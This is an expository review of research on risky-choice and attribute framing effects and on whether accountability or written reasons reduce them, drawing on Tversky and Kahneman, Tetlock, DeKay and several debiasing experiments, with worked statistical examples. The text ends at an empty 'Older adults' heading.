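# How accountability and the duty to give reasons change framing effects

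## Framing effects and the demand for reasons

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same options and outcomes in different words. Studies usually compare a gain frame, which presents outcomes as what people save or win, with a loss frame, which presents the same outcomes as what they lose. Psychologists and economists have studied the effect since the early 1980s, mostly by asking people to choose on paper or on a screen without requiring them to explain their choices.

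Outside the laboratory, people must give reasons for many of their decisions. A doctor explains a treatment to a family, a civil servant defends a programme to a committee, and someone who approves a plan drawn up by an AI system may have to record why. Some experiments find a smaller framing effect when people must justify their choice, as one might expect if giving reasons makes them look past the wording, but others find no change or a larger effect.

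### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Their questionnaire asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to choose between two programmes for fighting an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people in the United States. One group of 152 students read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

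| | Sure option | Risky option | Chose sure | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance of 600 saved, 2/3 chance of none saved | 72% | 28% |
| Loss frame | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

In both versions, the sure option leaves 400 people dead, and the risky option leaves an average of (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 600) = 400 dead. It is reasonable to prefer either option, but the preference should be the same in both versions, a requirement that decision theorists call description invariance. Instead, support for the sure option fell from 72% in the first version to 22% in the second. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

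They explained it with prospect theory, their own account of choice under risk, in which people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from a neutral reference point. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" sets it at no deaths, so every victim is a loss. Each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before it. For example, the difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120.

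A simple calculation shows how this produces the reversal. Suppose the felt value of a number of lives is its square root, a rule invented here because it is easy to check. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the sure option wins. Losing 400 people for certain feels as bad as 20, while a two-in-three chance of losing 600 feels as bad as 16.3, so the gamble wins. Tversky and Kahneman add that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which further favors the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses. The theory's more famous claim, that losses hurt more than equal gains please, doesn't help explain the reversal, because it makes both options in the loss frame look worse by the same factor.

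DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, points out that prospect theory does not specify how people should evaluate a phrase such as "400 people will not be saved". Fuzzy-trace theory, one of the alternatives he tests, holds that people reduce the options to their gist. In the gain frame, the choice becomes "some people saved" against "some saved or none saved", and the sure option sounds better. In the loss frame, it becomes "some die" against "some die or none die", and the gamble sounds better. On this account, a frame influences how people feel about the options and also gives them a reason they can offer for their choice.

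The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, where the options differ in risk and the wording changes people's willingness to gamble. Attribute framing is simpler and involves no gamble. A single feature of one thing gets a favourable or unfavourable label, as when a butcher sells the same minced beef as 80% lean or 20% fat. People rate the beef more highly under the lean label, and most researchers attribute this to the good or bad associations of the words. A demand for reasons could plausibly affect one kind of framing and not the other, so a result about beef labels is weak evidence about the disease problem.

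### How large the effect is

The risky-choice effect replicates about as reliably as anything in psychology, though it is usually smaller than in the original 1981 experiment. DeKay recruited 1,943 American adults and kept 1,697 after removing suspect, incomplete and inconsistent responses. The sample roughly matched the census on gender, race, region and income. Each participant answered four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, worded in one of 18 combinations of option descriptions, nine for each frame. Among the 118 people who read the classic wording, 23.8% of choices were for the risky option in the gain frame and 47.5% in the loss frame. The shift was clear, but a narrow majority of choices in the loss frame still went to the sure option, so researchers should not expect a new experiment to reproduce the original reversal of majorities.

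Other large samples suggest a similar effect size. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratcliff, Vianello and colleagues (2014) reran 13 earlier findings in many laboratories, and ten replicated consistently. The effect in the disease problem was 0.60 standard deviations. In general, effect sizes differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between the United States and other countries. Im and Chen (2022) compared more than 100,000 people in 49 countries and found a standardised difference of 0.61, or roughly 30 percentage points if the two shares lie evenly around one half.

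### Measuring what accountability does

To compare the experiments, let F be the share of people who choose the risky option in the loss frame minus the share who choose it in the gain frame. F is zero if the wording doesn't change these shares. It is 78 − 28 = 50 points for Tversky and Kahneman and 23.7 points for DeKay's classic wording.

To measure how accountability changes the framing effect F, an experimenter must measure F in two groups, people who must answer for their choice and people who need not. The moderation is F with accountability minus F without it. It is negative if accountability reduces the framing effect, zero if it leaves the effect unchanged, and positive if it amplifies the effect. The numbers below are invented.

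| | Risky choices, gain frame | Risky choices, loss frame | F | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accountability | 30% | 60% | 30 | |
| Accountability, effect reduced | 35% | 50% | 15 | −15 |
| Accountability, effect unchanged | 45% | 75% | 30 | 0 |
| Accountability, effect amplified | 20% | 65% | 45 | +15 |

In the "unchanged" row, accountability has made people bolder by 15 points in each frame, but they are exactly as sensitive to the wording as before. An experiment that used only the loss frame would have shown a large effect of accountability, but not whether accountability changed the framing effect.

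Moderation also takes many participants to measure, because it is a difference between two differences. If the true shares without accountability are close to DeKay's, about 24% and 47%, and an experimenter puts 50 people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the moderation is about 13 points, and the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about 26 points. Even if accountability eliminated the framing effect, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the change more often than not. Estimating the moderation to within 10 points takes around 330 people per group, more than 1,300 in all. A small experiment that finds no change in the framing effect under accountability may therefore have been too small to detect one.

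F can come from two kinds of experiment. In a one-frame design, each person sees only one description, and the experimenter compares separate groups, as Tversky and Kahneman did. In a two-frame design, each person sees both descriptions, usually with other tasks or some time in between, so the experimenter can count how many people switch. The two-frame design provides more information per participant, but people may notice that they are answering the same question twice and repeat their first answer to be consistent.

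Another weakness of the one-frame design is that F is a net figure. It equals the share of people who would switch from the sure option to the gamble when the wording changes from gains to losses, minus the share who would switch the opposite way. The 1981 percentages are equally consistent with 50% switching in the expected direction and nobody in reverse, and with 72% switching as expected and 22% in reverse. For this reason, DeKay warns against assuming that comparisons between groups hold for individuals. A procedure could reduce F to zero even if the change in wording still made a fifth of people switch in each direction.

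### Are the two descriptions really equivalent?

All of this assumes that the two frames mean the same thing, and some psychologists deny it. A speaker who calls a glass half full may be hinting that it was emptier before, and Leong, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, present experiments suggesting that such inferences are enough to produce attribute framing effects. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, objects that people may read the numbers in the disease problem differently. He gave people a similar problem about 600 lives in a war zone and asked how they had read the number in the sure option. Sixty-four percent had taken it to mean "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so someone who reads the options this way can sensibly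 change their choice with the frame. Mandel found a framing effect only among those readers. When he added "exactly" to the options in another experiment, F fell from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people per group the drop was not statistically significant (p = .293). Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect. They also report that a colleague, Uri Simonsohn, uses "exactly" in his yearly classroom version, where 63% of students choose the sure option in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame, an F of 38. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2015), in *Framing Effects are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, trained people to fill in the missing half of each description and also concluded that the effect survives. DeKay spelled out both halves for 477 of his participants (200 saved and 400 not saved, for example),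 and 25.0% chose the risky option in the gain frame and 34.9% in the loss frame. F was 9.9 points, well below 23.7 but clearly above zero.

So incomplete wording probably accounts for a good part of the classic effect, perhaps more than half of it in DeKay's sample, but not all of it. This makes accountability experiments harder to interpret, because people who expect questions may read more carefully and work out that 200 saved means 400 dead. F would then fall because the ambiguity is gone, even though their attitude to risk hasn't changed. A positive F also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* argues that breaking a rule of rationality in a contrived experiment does not show that people will do badly in their natural surroundings. F measures how far choices depend on the wording, whatever the cause. That dependence is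 a problem for someone who approves other people's plans, even when each inference is reasonable, because whoever writes the plan chooses the words.

### Three demands that are easy to confuse

"Having to justify a decision" can mean different things. An official who must pick one of the two disease programmes may have to fill in a box headed "reasons" on a form, whether or not anyone will ever question what she writes. This is a justification requirement. She can meet it with one sentence taken from the frame, that this programme saves 200 people for certain, without having to think about the other 400.

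Alternatively, she may write nothing but know that she might have to justify her choice to a parliamentary committee. This is the kind of accountability that matters most here. She now has in mind an audience that can challenge her and may well ask about the 400. Her response will depend on what she thinks the committee wants to hear and on whether she learns of the hearing before or after she signs, since after signing she has a decision to defend.

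Her ministry might also ignore her reasons and promote or dismiss her according to the number of survivors, which is outcome accountability. In the disease problem, the gamble fails two times out of three in both frames, so an official who takes it will probably have to answer for 600 deaths. Fear of this could deter her from gambling. But it could deter her equally in both frames, and then the share of risky choices would fall by the same amount in each and F would not change.

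Paying people by results creates a similar pressure without an audience, and Tversky and Kahneman have some evidence on it from a related problem. They asked people to make two choices between monetary gambles at the same time. The most popular pair of answers, which 73% of respondents gave, amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose a pair that amounted to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. Another group played a modified version for real money and made much the same choices, so stakes alone did not lead people to combine the gambles for themselves. When the experimenters added up the gambles and showed the totals, all 86 respondents took the better pair.

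A single instruction in an experiment can easily combine these demands, for example by telling people to write down their reasons because a researcher will interview them about their choice afterwards. If F then changes, the writing or the prospect of the interview may be the cause. *Reference-Point Theory*, a paper on why people differ in their appetite for risk, lists whether participants provide rationales among the factors that affect the size of the disease effect. That factor concerns giving reasons and shouldn't be read as a finding about accountability. To separate the two, an experiment needs one group that writes reasons nobody will question and another that expects questions but writes nothing, with both frames used in each group.

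## How accountability changes thinking, and why timing matters

An official who expects a parliamentary committee to question her choice of disease programme can pick the one the committee favours, if she knows which it is, or look for weak points in both before choosing. If she has already signed off on one, she can gather arguments for it. In the 1980s Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a theory that predicts how people will respond based on whether they know their audience's views and whether they have already committed themselves.

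Tetlock wanted to reconcile findings about accountability that seemed to conflict. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) lists some of them. Negotiators who had to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise. People who had to justify their impressions of a stranger took more notice of evidence that didn't fit. Decision makers with insecure jobs and a sceptical board to answer to were the most likely to put more resources into a failing policy.

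### Conformity, self-criticism and bolstering

The theory assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who knows what the audience thinks, and has not yet taken a position, can adopt the audience's view instead of weighing both sides. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic, and it results in conformity, even among people with professional experience. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, simulated a meeting about advertising copy with staff from several agencies and found that accountability could lead them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, which was not always the most accurate.

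If she doesn't know the audience's views, she can't take that shortcut. Any position might meet an objection, so she has a motive to anticipate objections and check whether her position holds up against them. This pre-emptive self-criticism is the main reason to hope that accountability might weaken a framing effect.

Once people have committed themselves to a position, changing sides or admitting doubts would make them look weak or inconsistent, so they put their effort into defensive bolstering, which means finding reasons why they were right and their critics are wrong. People can also mix responses to accountability. Someone facing an unknown audience, for example, may guess at its views, move partway towards the guess and still think hard about objections.

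Tetlock and colleagues tested all three predictions in one experiment. They randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked for their views on affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants learned that their answers were anonymous and that researchers elsewhere would analyse them. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew nothing about that person's politics, some knew the person was consistently liberal, and some knew the person was consistently conservative. Half of the groups wrote down their thoughts on the issues before marking their attitudes on rating scales, and the other half wrote them down afterwards.

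Two coders scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity, on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing the innocent scored 3, for seeing two sides without connecting them. Someone who also worked out when each consideration should prevail scored 5. The attitude scores in the table also run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers mean more liberal attitudes.

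| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, attitudes first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, attitudes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

An audience with unknown views raised the complexity of people's thinking by about half a point when they wrote before taking a stand, but lowered it by a quarter of a point when they wrote afterward. Commitment alone did not simplify thinking, since people with no audience scored about the same in either order. Bolstering appeared only when people had already taken a stand and had an audience to defend it to.

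People also conformed, but only if they wrote before marking the scales. They moved 0.69 points towards a liberal partner and 0.43 towards a conservative one, while people who marked the scales first hardly moved. This surprised the experimenters, because if conformity were an effortless shortcut, it should have appeared in both orders. They concluded that conforming had taken some thought, and that people shifted because they had spent the writing time imagining how their partner saw the issue.

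The gain from self-criticism was real but small in absolute terms, as the average of 2.05 was still well below the 3 that a coder would give for plainly recognising two sides. The participants were mostly liberal, which may explain why they moved less towards the conservative partner. People who scored high on social anxiety were more self-critical before committing themselves and showed more bolstering afterwards, at least with a conservative partner.

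Another limit, more important for framing, is that the experiment didn't test what happens when people learn of accountability only after they have decided. Everyone with an audience knew about the conversation before marking an attitude; some wrote down their thoughts before marking it and others afterwards. People who marked the scales first may even have criticised themselves silently beforehand, without their later notes showing it. But the notes do show how a record of reasons can mislead. People who knew all along that they would face questions still wrote a more one-sided account if they had already taken a stand, and their thoughts matched their attitudes more closely (correlations of about 0.75, against about 0.6 for those who wrote first).

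### Learning of accountability early or late

Suppose the official learns of the hearing before she opens her briefing paper. She can then read it with the committee in mind, so accountability can affect what she notices, how she interprets it, what she remembers, how she weighs it and what she chooses. If she learns of the hearing after reading but before choosing, she can still weigh the considerations again, but she works from an impression she has already formed. Both cases count as predecisional accountability, because she has not yet committed herself. If she learns only after signing, accountability is postdecisional, and unless she can reverse her choice, she can change only her defence of it.

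Tetlock's other experiments suggest that the difference between the first two moments is large. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), he asked 72 people to act as jurors in a murder case. Jurors in these tasks often show a primacy effect, giving too much weight to the evidence they read first. Those who begin with the incriminating items read the later, exonerating ones with suspicion, and end up surer of the suspect's guilt than those who read the same items in reverse. Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989) reports that expecting to justify a verdict removed the primacy effect and improved people's memory of the evidence. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, which summarizes a theoretical essay Tetlock published in 1985, adds that the benefit appeared only when people knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence.

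Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, found much the same with a task that has right answers. They showed people how real test-takers had answered 16 questions from a personality test and asked them to predict the same test-takers' answers to 16 more. One group expected to remain anonymous. Another learned before seeing the first 16 answers that they would have to justify their predictions. A third learned this after seeing those answers but before making their predictions, when they still had time to think harder. The group told early formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately and had a more realistic sense of how often they were right than either of the other groups.

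This is probably because people interpret information as they take it in. By the time the late group heard that they would have to explain themselves, they had already formed an impression of each test-taker and could not easily recall details they had ignored. The jurors faced the same difficulty.

Timing could have a weaker effect in framing problems than in these tasks, because the disease problem is only a few lines long and participants can usually reread it while they choose. An official who learns of the hearing after her first reading can go back to "200 people saved" and ask what happens to the rest. If the experimenter removes the text before she learns of the hearing, her position is closer to that of Tetlock's jurors. An experiment on timing and framing would therefore have to control both when people learn that they are accountable and whether they can reread the options.

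In *Accountability: A Social Check on the Fundamental Attribution Error* (1985), Tetlock studied the habit of taking a message at face value, which is closer to framing. In the standard task, people read an essay whose writer was assigned a side of an issue. They tend to conclude that the writer believes the essay, even when they know the writer had no choice. Accountability reduced this error by making readers more sensitive to the pressure on the writer. A reader of a framed option could make a similar correction by remembering that someone chose the wording.

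These experiments were small. The 72 jurors were split by the order of evidence and by whether they received no, early or late notice, which left at most about 12 people in each combination. That may be enough to detect a large effect, but it is too few to measure precisely how much timing matters.

A later adaptation of the juror task supports part of the original result. In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, participants read nine items suggesting that the chief executive of a bankrupt semi-public organisation had mismanaged it and nine suggesting that he had not. They couldn't take notes or reread the items. Telling participants that they would be held accountable had no detectable effect in the first two samples, of 86 students and 77 regulators, and the debriefings suggested that some people had missed or ignored the notice. In a third sample, of 85 judges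 and other legal professionals, the experimenter told some participants that they would have to explain their judgment face to face to colleagues and professors. They remembered more items correctly (p = .008) and made fewer errors (p = .027), but they were no more likely to connect the arguments into a line of reasoning instead of listing them.

Accountability thus made experienced lawyers read more carefully, but it did not make them think in the more complex way that Tetlock's theory emphasises. The first two samples also suggest that if accountability appears to leave F unchanged in a framing experiment, one possible reason is that participants did not realise they were accountable.

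### Do people think differently or only answer differently?

Accountable people might think exactly as before but give safer answers. A person who expects criticism could move every estimate towards the middle of the scale, because moderate answers are easier to defend. In a framing experiment, such a person might pick the option that is easier to explain while privately preferring the other.

The timing results suggest that this is not a complete explanation. In the personality task, people told early and people told late both knew when they answered that they would have to justify themselves, so both groups had the same motive to sound reasonable. Yet the group told early made more accurate predictions. Caution also doesn't easily explain that greater accuracy or the lawyers' better memory.

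Tetlock and Boettger ran an experiment to separate the two explanations. They asked 160 students, ten in each condition, to predict things such as the grades of a student called Robert from a few facts about him. Some learned only that he studied 31 hours a week. Others also learned that he found his courses very interesting and enjoyed intellectual work, which are further reasons to expect high grades. Accountable participants responded more strongly to these extra relevant facts than unaccountable participants did. If accountability merely made people cautious, their predictions should have been less extreme with or without those facts. Accountable participants also gave more weight to irrelevant facts (the dilution effect), so accountability had made them use more of the information but had not made them better at judging which of it was relevant.

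The evidence on political attitudes is more mixed. Participants in the 1989 experiment believed that their written thoughts were confidential but that their partner would see their attitude ratings. The thoughts still became more complex, which suggests that participants changed how they thought as well as how they presented themselves. But when the experimenters adjusted for the numbers of liberal and conservative thoughts, the shift in attitudes towards a known audience's views shrank but did not disappear. The remaining shift may have been for show, or it may reflect thoughts that a simple count misses.

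Accountability also has different effects from having to communicate a view or caring more about the result. Tetlock and colleagues point out that expecting to pass on information to someone who knows nothing about the subject makes people more prone to the attribution error, while expecting to justify themselves makes them less prone to it. Accountability has also reduced overconfidence, whereas making a judgment more important has increased it. So a framing experiment that raises the stakes, or asks people to summarise their choice for a stranger, is a poor substitute for one in which they must justify their choice to a critic.

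In framing studies, it is harder than in the personality task to tell whether accountability changes people's thinking or only how they present it, because neither disease programme is correct and researchers can't use accuracy as a check. Researchers could instead ask some participants to make a second, confidential choice. If the frame affects the public choice less than the private one, accountability has changed what people are willing to say more than what they prefer.

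### When accountability helps

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. It found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour. The most common effect was that people took longer to decide. About 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% used student samples. Effects were consistently larger among students than among professionals.

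This pattern makes it likely that accountability will get people to spend more time on a framing problem, but it does not show that the extra time will stop the frame from influencing their answers. The review covers many kinds of task, some of which include the information needed for a better answer. A person who reads only one description of the disease problem has to supply part of that information herself.

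Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asked when accountability reduces a bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. They argued that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically when they learn before forming an opinion that they will be accountable, and when they do not know the audience's views. The other conditions are that people believe the audience wants an accurate answer, cares more about how they reached it than about any particular result, knows the subject reasonably well and has a legitimate reason to ask.

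The experiments on timing and political attitudes bear directly on early notice and unknown views. An informed audience should help because a critic who knows nothing about epidemics is unlikely to ask about the 400 people whom the gain frame leaves out. The preference for judging the method over the result draws on the contrast between process and outcome accountability, which is the subject of a handbook chapter by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. All of these are conditions for harder thinking, which does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

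These conditions are also difficult to arrange. A senior official usually knows much of what her minister and her committee want. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that experimenters can control who answers to whom and under what rules, whereas people in government answer to several audiences at once, and that too many audiences can cause "analysis paralysis". In his 1985 essay, he was interested in multiple advocacy as a remedy, in which people from different parts of an organisation argue opposing cases before a decision. Psych Safety explains that this depends on leaders keeping their own views to themselves, so that participants have no chance to conform to them.

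Simonson and Nye (1992) proposed in *The Effect of Accountability on Susceptibility to Decision Errors* that accountability reduces an error only if people can anticipate which answer the audience will judge rational, or can find that answer by thinking harder. Accountability may therefore help with Tversky and Kahneman's pair of monetary gambles, because anyone who adds up the gambles can find the better combination and easily defend it. In the disease problem, by contrast, both options are defensible, and a person who has seen only one wording has no second choice to compare with the first.

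### What these theories predict for a single frame

None of the timing experiments described here used a framing problem, so we can only infer their implications for the framing effect F. DeKay's results for the classic wording, where F was 23.7 points, can represent choices made without accountability.

Suppose first that people know their audience dislikes gambles, and that 30% of them conform by taking the sure option whatever the wording. The rest choose as before. Risky choices fall to 16.7% in the gain frame and 33.3% in the loss frame, so F falls to 16.6 points. The framing effect has shrunk by almost a third even though nobody has recognized that the two frames describe the same choice. The 30% followed their audience's preference, and would have done so just as readily if it had been a bad one.

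Conformity can also increase the framing effect. If the committee wrote the briefing paper, the official may read "saved" as a hint that the committee values certain rescues. Suppose 30% of people follow the hint, choosing the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame. The share of risky choices is then 16.7% in the gain frame and 63.3% in the loss frame, and F nearly doubles to 46.6 points. The prediction for a known audience therefore depends on whether people learn the audience's views independently of the description.

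Tetlock's theory predicts that people will think self-critically if they learn early that they must justify their choice to an audience whose views they don't know. This could lead them to work out the missing half of the description. If half of the accountable people did so and then chose like the participants for whom DeKay spelled out both halves, 24.4% of accountable people would choose the risky option in the gain frame and 41.2% in the loss frame. F, the difference, would be 16.8 points.

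That F is almost the same as in the example of conformity to a cautious committee, so a researcher who reported only F could not tell which process had produced it. The share of risky choices in each frame would give a clue. Conformity to a cautious audience lowers that share in both frames, while self-criticism in this example lowers it in the loss frame and barely changes it in the gain frame.

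Simonson and Nye's theory gives less reason for hope. The official may think hard about the committee's objections and find none that favours one programme, because there is no answer that any reasonable committee would regard as the rational one. She may also look for objections in the terms of the description she was given. In the gain frame, she could worry that the gamble might save nobody, decide that this would be impossible to defend and choose the sure option with more conviction. F would then be no smaller, even though she had thought more carefully.

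The two theories therefore differ on whether self-criticism brings to mind the half of the description that the frame leaves out. Experimenters could test this by asking people to list their thoughts before choosing and counting how many in the gain frame mention the deaths. If accountability raises that number and F falls, Tetlock's mechanism is probably at work. If people write longer and more complex thoughts but only about the survivors, extra effort is unlikely to reduce F.

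If people learn that they must justify a decision only after they have made it, accountability cannot change F for that decision. An experiment that measured only the original choice would therefore find zero moderation by design. To study postdecisional accountability, the experimenter has to let people revise their choice or make another one. If bolstering occurs, people who expect to defend their first answer should be more reluctant to abandon it.

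## Written reasons when people see only one description

A requirement to give reasons, such as the "reasons" box on an official's form, is easy to reproduce in an experiment. Experimenters give each person one version of a framing problem and ask some of them to write reasons for their choice, which nobody will question. They then compare the size of the framing effect, F, between the people who write reasons and the people who don't.

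Some experiments ask for a choice and a reason together, so a person can tick an option first and then think of a reason for it. Other experiments have people write before they choose, or list the good and bad points of both options, which makes them spend at least a few lines on the option they will reject.

### Experiments that report a smaller effect

Researchers who think written reasons weaken framing often cite Miller and Fagley (1991), *The effects of framing, problem variations and providing rationale on choice*. Participants read one version of the disease problem and several choices between monetary gambles, and Miller and Fagley asked half of them for a rationale. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, report that the frame significantly influenced choices only among people who gave no rationale. It is unclear whether the others wrote their rationales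 before making their final choice. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, says they did. But LeBoeuf and Shafir describe Miller and Fagley's request as virtually identical to their own, which asked people to state a preference and explain it.

The results also look less clear when each problem is considered separately. As LeBoeuf and Shafir point out, two of Miller and Fagley's problems showed a framing effect only when participants gave no rationale. Another showed an effect only when participants gave one, and several showed no effect in either group. We can't use a problem with no framing effect in the control group to test whether giving reasons reduces the effect.

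The framing effects may have been absent because Miller and Fagley used monetary gambles, not because they ran the experiment badly. Heilman and Miclea (2016) found framing effects in problems about health and about nature and objects, but not in financial ones, and the size of the effect varied even between problems on the same subject.

Chance is another possible explanation, even for the two problems that seem to show a benefit. Suppose that F is 23.7 points with or without reasons (DeKay's figure for the classic wording) and that each of the four groups has 35 people. A comparison of two groups will then detect the framing effect 57% of the time. In about one experiment in four (0.57 × 0.43), the effect will be significant without reasons and not significant with them, as if writing had removed it. In another quarter, writing will seem to have created it. To find out whether reasons reduce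 F, an experimenter has to test directly whether F differs between people who write reasons and people who don't.

Takemura (1994), in *Influence of elaboration on the framing of decision*, likewise found no framing effect among people who justified their choices. But in an experiment Takemura published a year earlier, people who did so still showed the effect.

Sieck and Yates (1997) examined whether people have to write their reasons before choosing for the writing to reduce the framing effect. Woodhead describes three groups of students. One group wrote about why their choice was the "smart thing to do" before making it, another knew they would have to write about it afterwards, and a control group wrote nothing. In the disease problem, the framing effect disappeared only among those who wrote first. In a problem about a scholarship, neither writing first nor expecting to write later removed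 it. If this result is right, officials who know they will have to give reasons on a form after deciding are as easily swayed by the wording as officials who don't have to give any.

The people who wrote before choosing also had much more time. LeBoeuf and Shafir note that Sieck and Yates made them think about the problem for 50 minutes before they chose. Such a long delay might have led them to elaborate on the problem, or just distracted them from its original wording, whether or not they wrote anything. Time alone may well matter. In an experiment with 114 people, Takemura's *Effect of Decision Time on Framing of Decision* found the usual reversal among those who thought for a relatively short time, but not among those who had longer.

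The effect did not really disappear either. Among people who gave a rationale, the share choosing the sure option was still 18 percentage points higher in the gain frame than in the loss frame, though Sieck and Yates did not report whether this gap was significant. The samples are too different to compare closely with DeKay's figure, but an 18-point gap gives little reason to think that the frame had stopped influencing people's choices.

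### Thinking of a reason before choosing

Lee and Lee (2009), in *Influences of Cognitive Processing Levels on Framing Effects in Decision Making of Risk*, suspected that a simple request for reasons often fails because people choose without effort and only start thinking when they have to write. They therefore told participants to have a clear reason in mind before choosing and to write it down afterwards. The control group received no such instruction. Neither group had a time limit.

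The participants were 140 psychology students in Seoul, about 35 in each combination of frame and instruction. Everyone answered four problems with the same structure and odds as the disease problem. The stakes were 600 human lives, 3,600 animals in the path of a forest fire, 600,000 won invested in a failing company, and crops threatened by drought. Each subtraction in the table starts with the share of risky choices in the loss frame.

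| At stake | F without reasons | F with reasons | Moderation, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lives | 79 − 44 = 35 | 60 − 46 = 14 | −21 ± 31 |
| Animals | 59 − 17 = 42 | 34 − 34 = 0 | −42 ± 30 |
| Money | 56 − 56 = 0 | 34 − 51 = −17 | −17 ± 33 |
| Crops | 38 − 27 = 11 | 26 − 17 = 9 | −2 ± 29 |

Lee and Lee tested the framing effect separately in each group. It was significant for human lives and for animals in the control group, but for none of the problems in the group that gave reasons, so they concluded that reasoning had removed it. The last column, calculated from their percentages and group sizes, supports that conclusion only for animals, where the fall is too large to attribute to chance, even allowing for the four problems tested. For human lives, the effect fell from 35 to 14 points, but a fall of that size could easily be due to chance differences between the people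 in each group.

Thinking of reasons also affected the two problems differently. With human lives, it barely changed choices in the gain frame but made people in the loss frame more cautious, as one would expect if some of them had filled in the missing half of the description. With animals, people became bolder in the gain frame and more cautious in the loss frame, until the two groups' choices matched. Lee and Lee did not ask people what they had noticed, so the percentages are only indirect evidence of it.

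In their other experiment, 90 students answered the same problems in 15 seconds each while remembering five letters. F rose to 47 points for human lives and was also 47 for crops. Lee and Lee take the two experiments together as evidence that framing effects come from quick, effortless thinking and that analysis weakens them. The comparison with the first experiment's control group is loose because that group had no time limit, but it suggests that people who are busy or hurried depend more on the wording.

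### Listing the pros and cons of a treatment

Several experimenters have used a choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer that McNeil and colleagues introduced in 1982. Of every 100 patients who have surgery, 10 die during the operation or soon after, while all 100 survive radiation treatment. More of the surgical patients survive in the longer run. The early deaths stand out when the figures describe mortality. Woodhead reports that 42% of McNeil's respondents chose radiation under this wording, compared with 25% when the figures described survival. For this problem, F is the share who choose radiation under the mortality wording minus the share who choose it under the survival wording, which was 17 points for McNeil's respondents.

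In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008) gave 102 undergraduates three descriptions of medical treatments. Some of the students listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the three cases, and in those two cases the students who made lists showed none. Almashat and colleagues suggest that a simple exercise like this could help patients.

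Woodhead used the same kind of exercise with 63 younger adults (average age 18.6) and 61 older adults (average age 76.8). She presented the cancer figures in three ways: as the number of patients alive or dead by each date, as the number who survived or died within each interval, and as life expectancy. People in the listing groups wrote down the pros and cons of both treatments and the information most relevant to their choice. The control groups put similar effort into questions about stress, dental hygiene and fitness, so having something to write could not by itself explain a difference between the groups.

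Among the younger adults in the control group, F was 37.5 points both with the figures by date and with the figures by interval. Listing reduced it to 22 and 17 points respectively, neither statistically significant. Woodhead had decided in advance to count a non-significant framing effect as successful debiasing. But she had only about 16 younger adults in each group, and experiments of that size usually fail to detect real effects. Her results imply moderations of −15 and −21 points, each with a margin of more than 45 points either way. If Almashat and colleagues divided their participants evenly, they had about 25 in each combination of wording and task, which would give a margin of nearly 40 points.

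Woodhead's two estimates for younger adults and Lee and Lee's estimate for human lives all suggest that listing reduces the framing effect by 15 to 21 points, or roughly half of the effect in the control groups. None of the three is reliable by itself, and two come from the same people. These experiments do not show that listing removes the effect. A reduction by half is a more realistic hope than complete removal, and a later experiment should be able to detect one.

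Listing pros and cons is also harder than giving a reason. Someone who reads that 10 patients in 100 die from surgery already has a reason to choose radiation and can copy it onto the form. If she must also write an advantage of surgery, she has to look at the later survival figures. An official who must list the drawbacks of the programme she prefers would likewise have to consider the deaths that the gain frame leaves out.

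### Older adults

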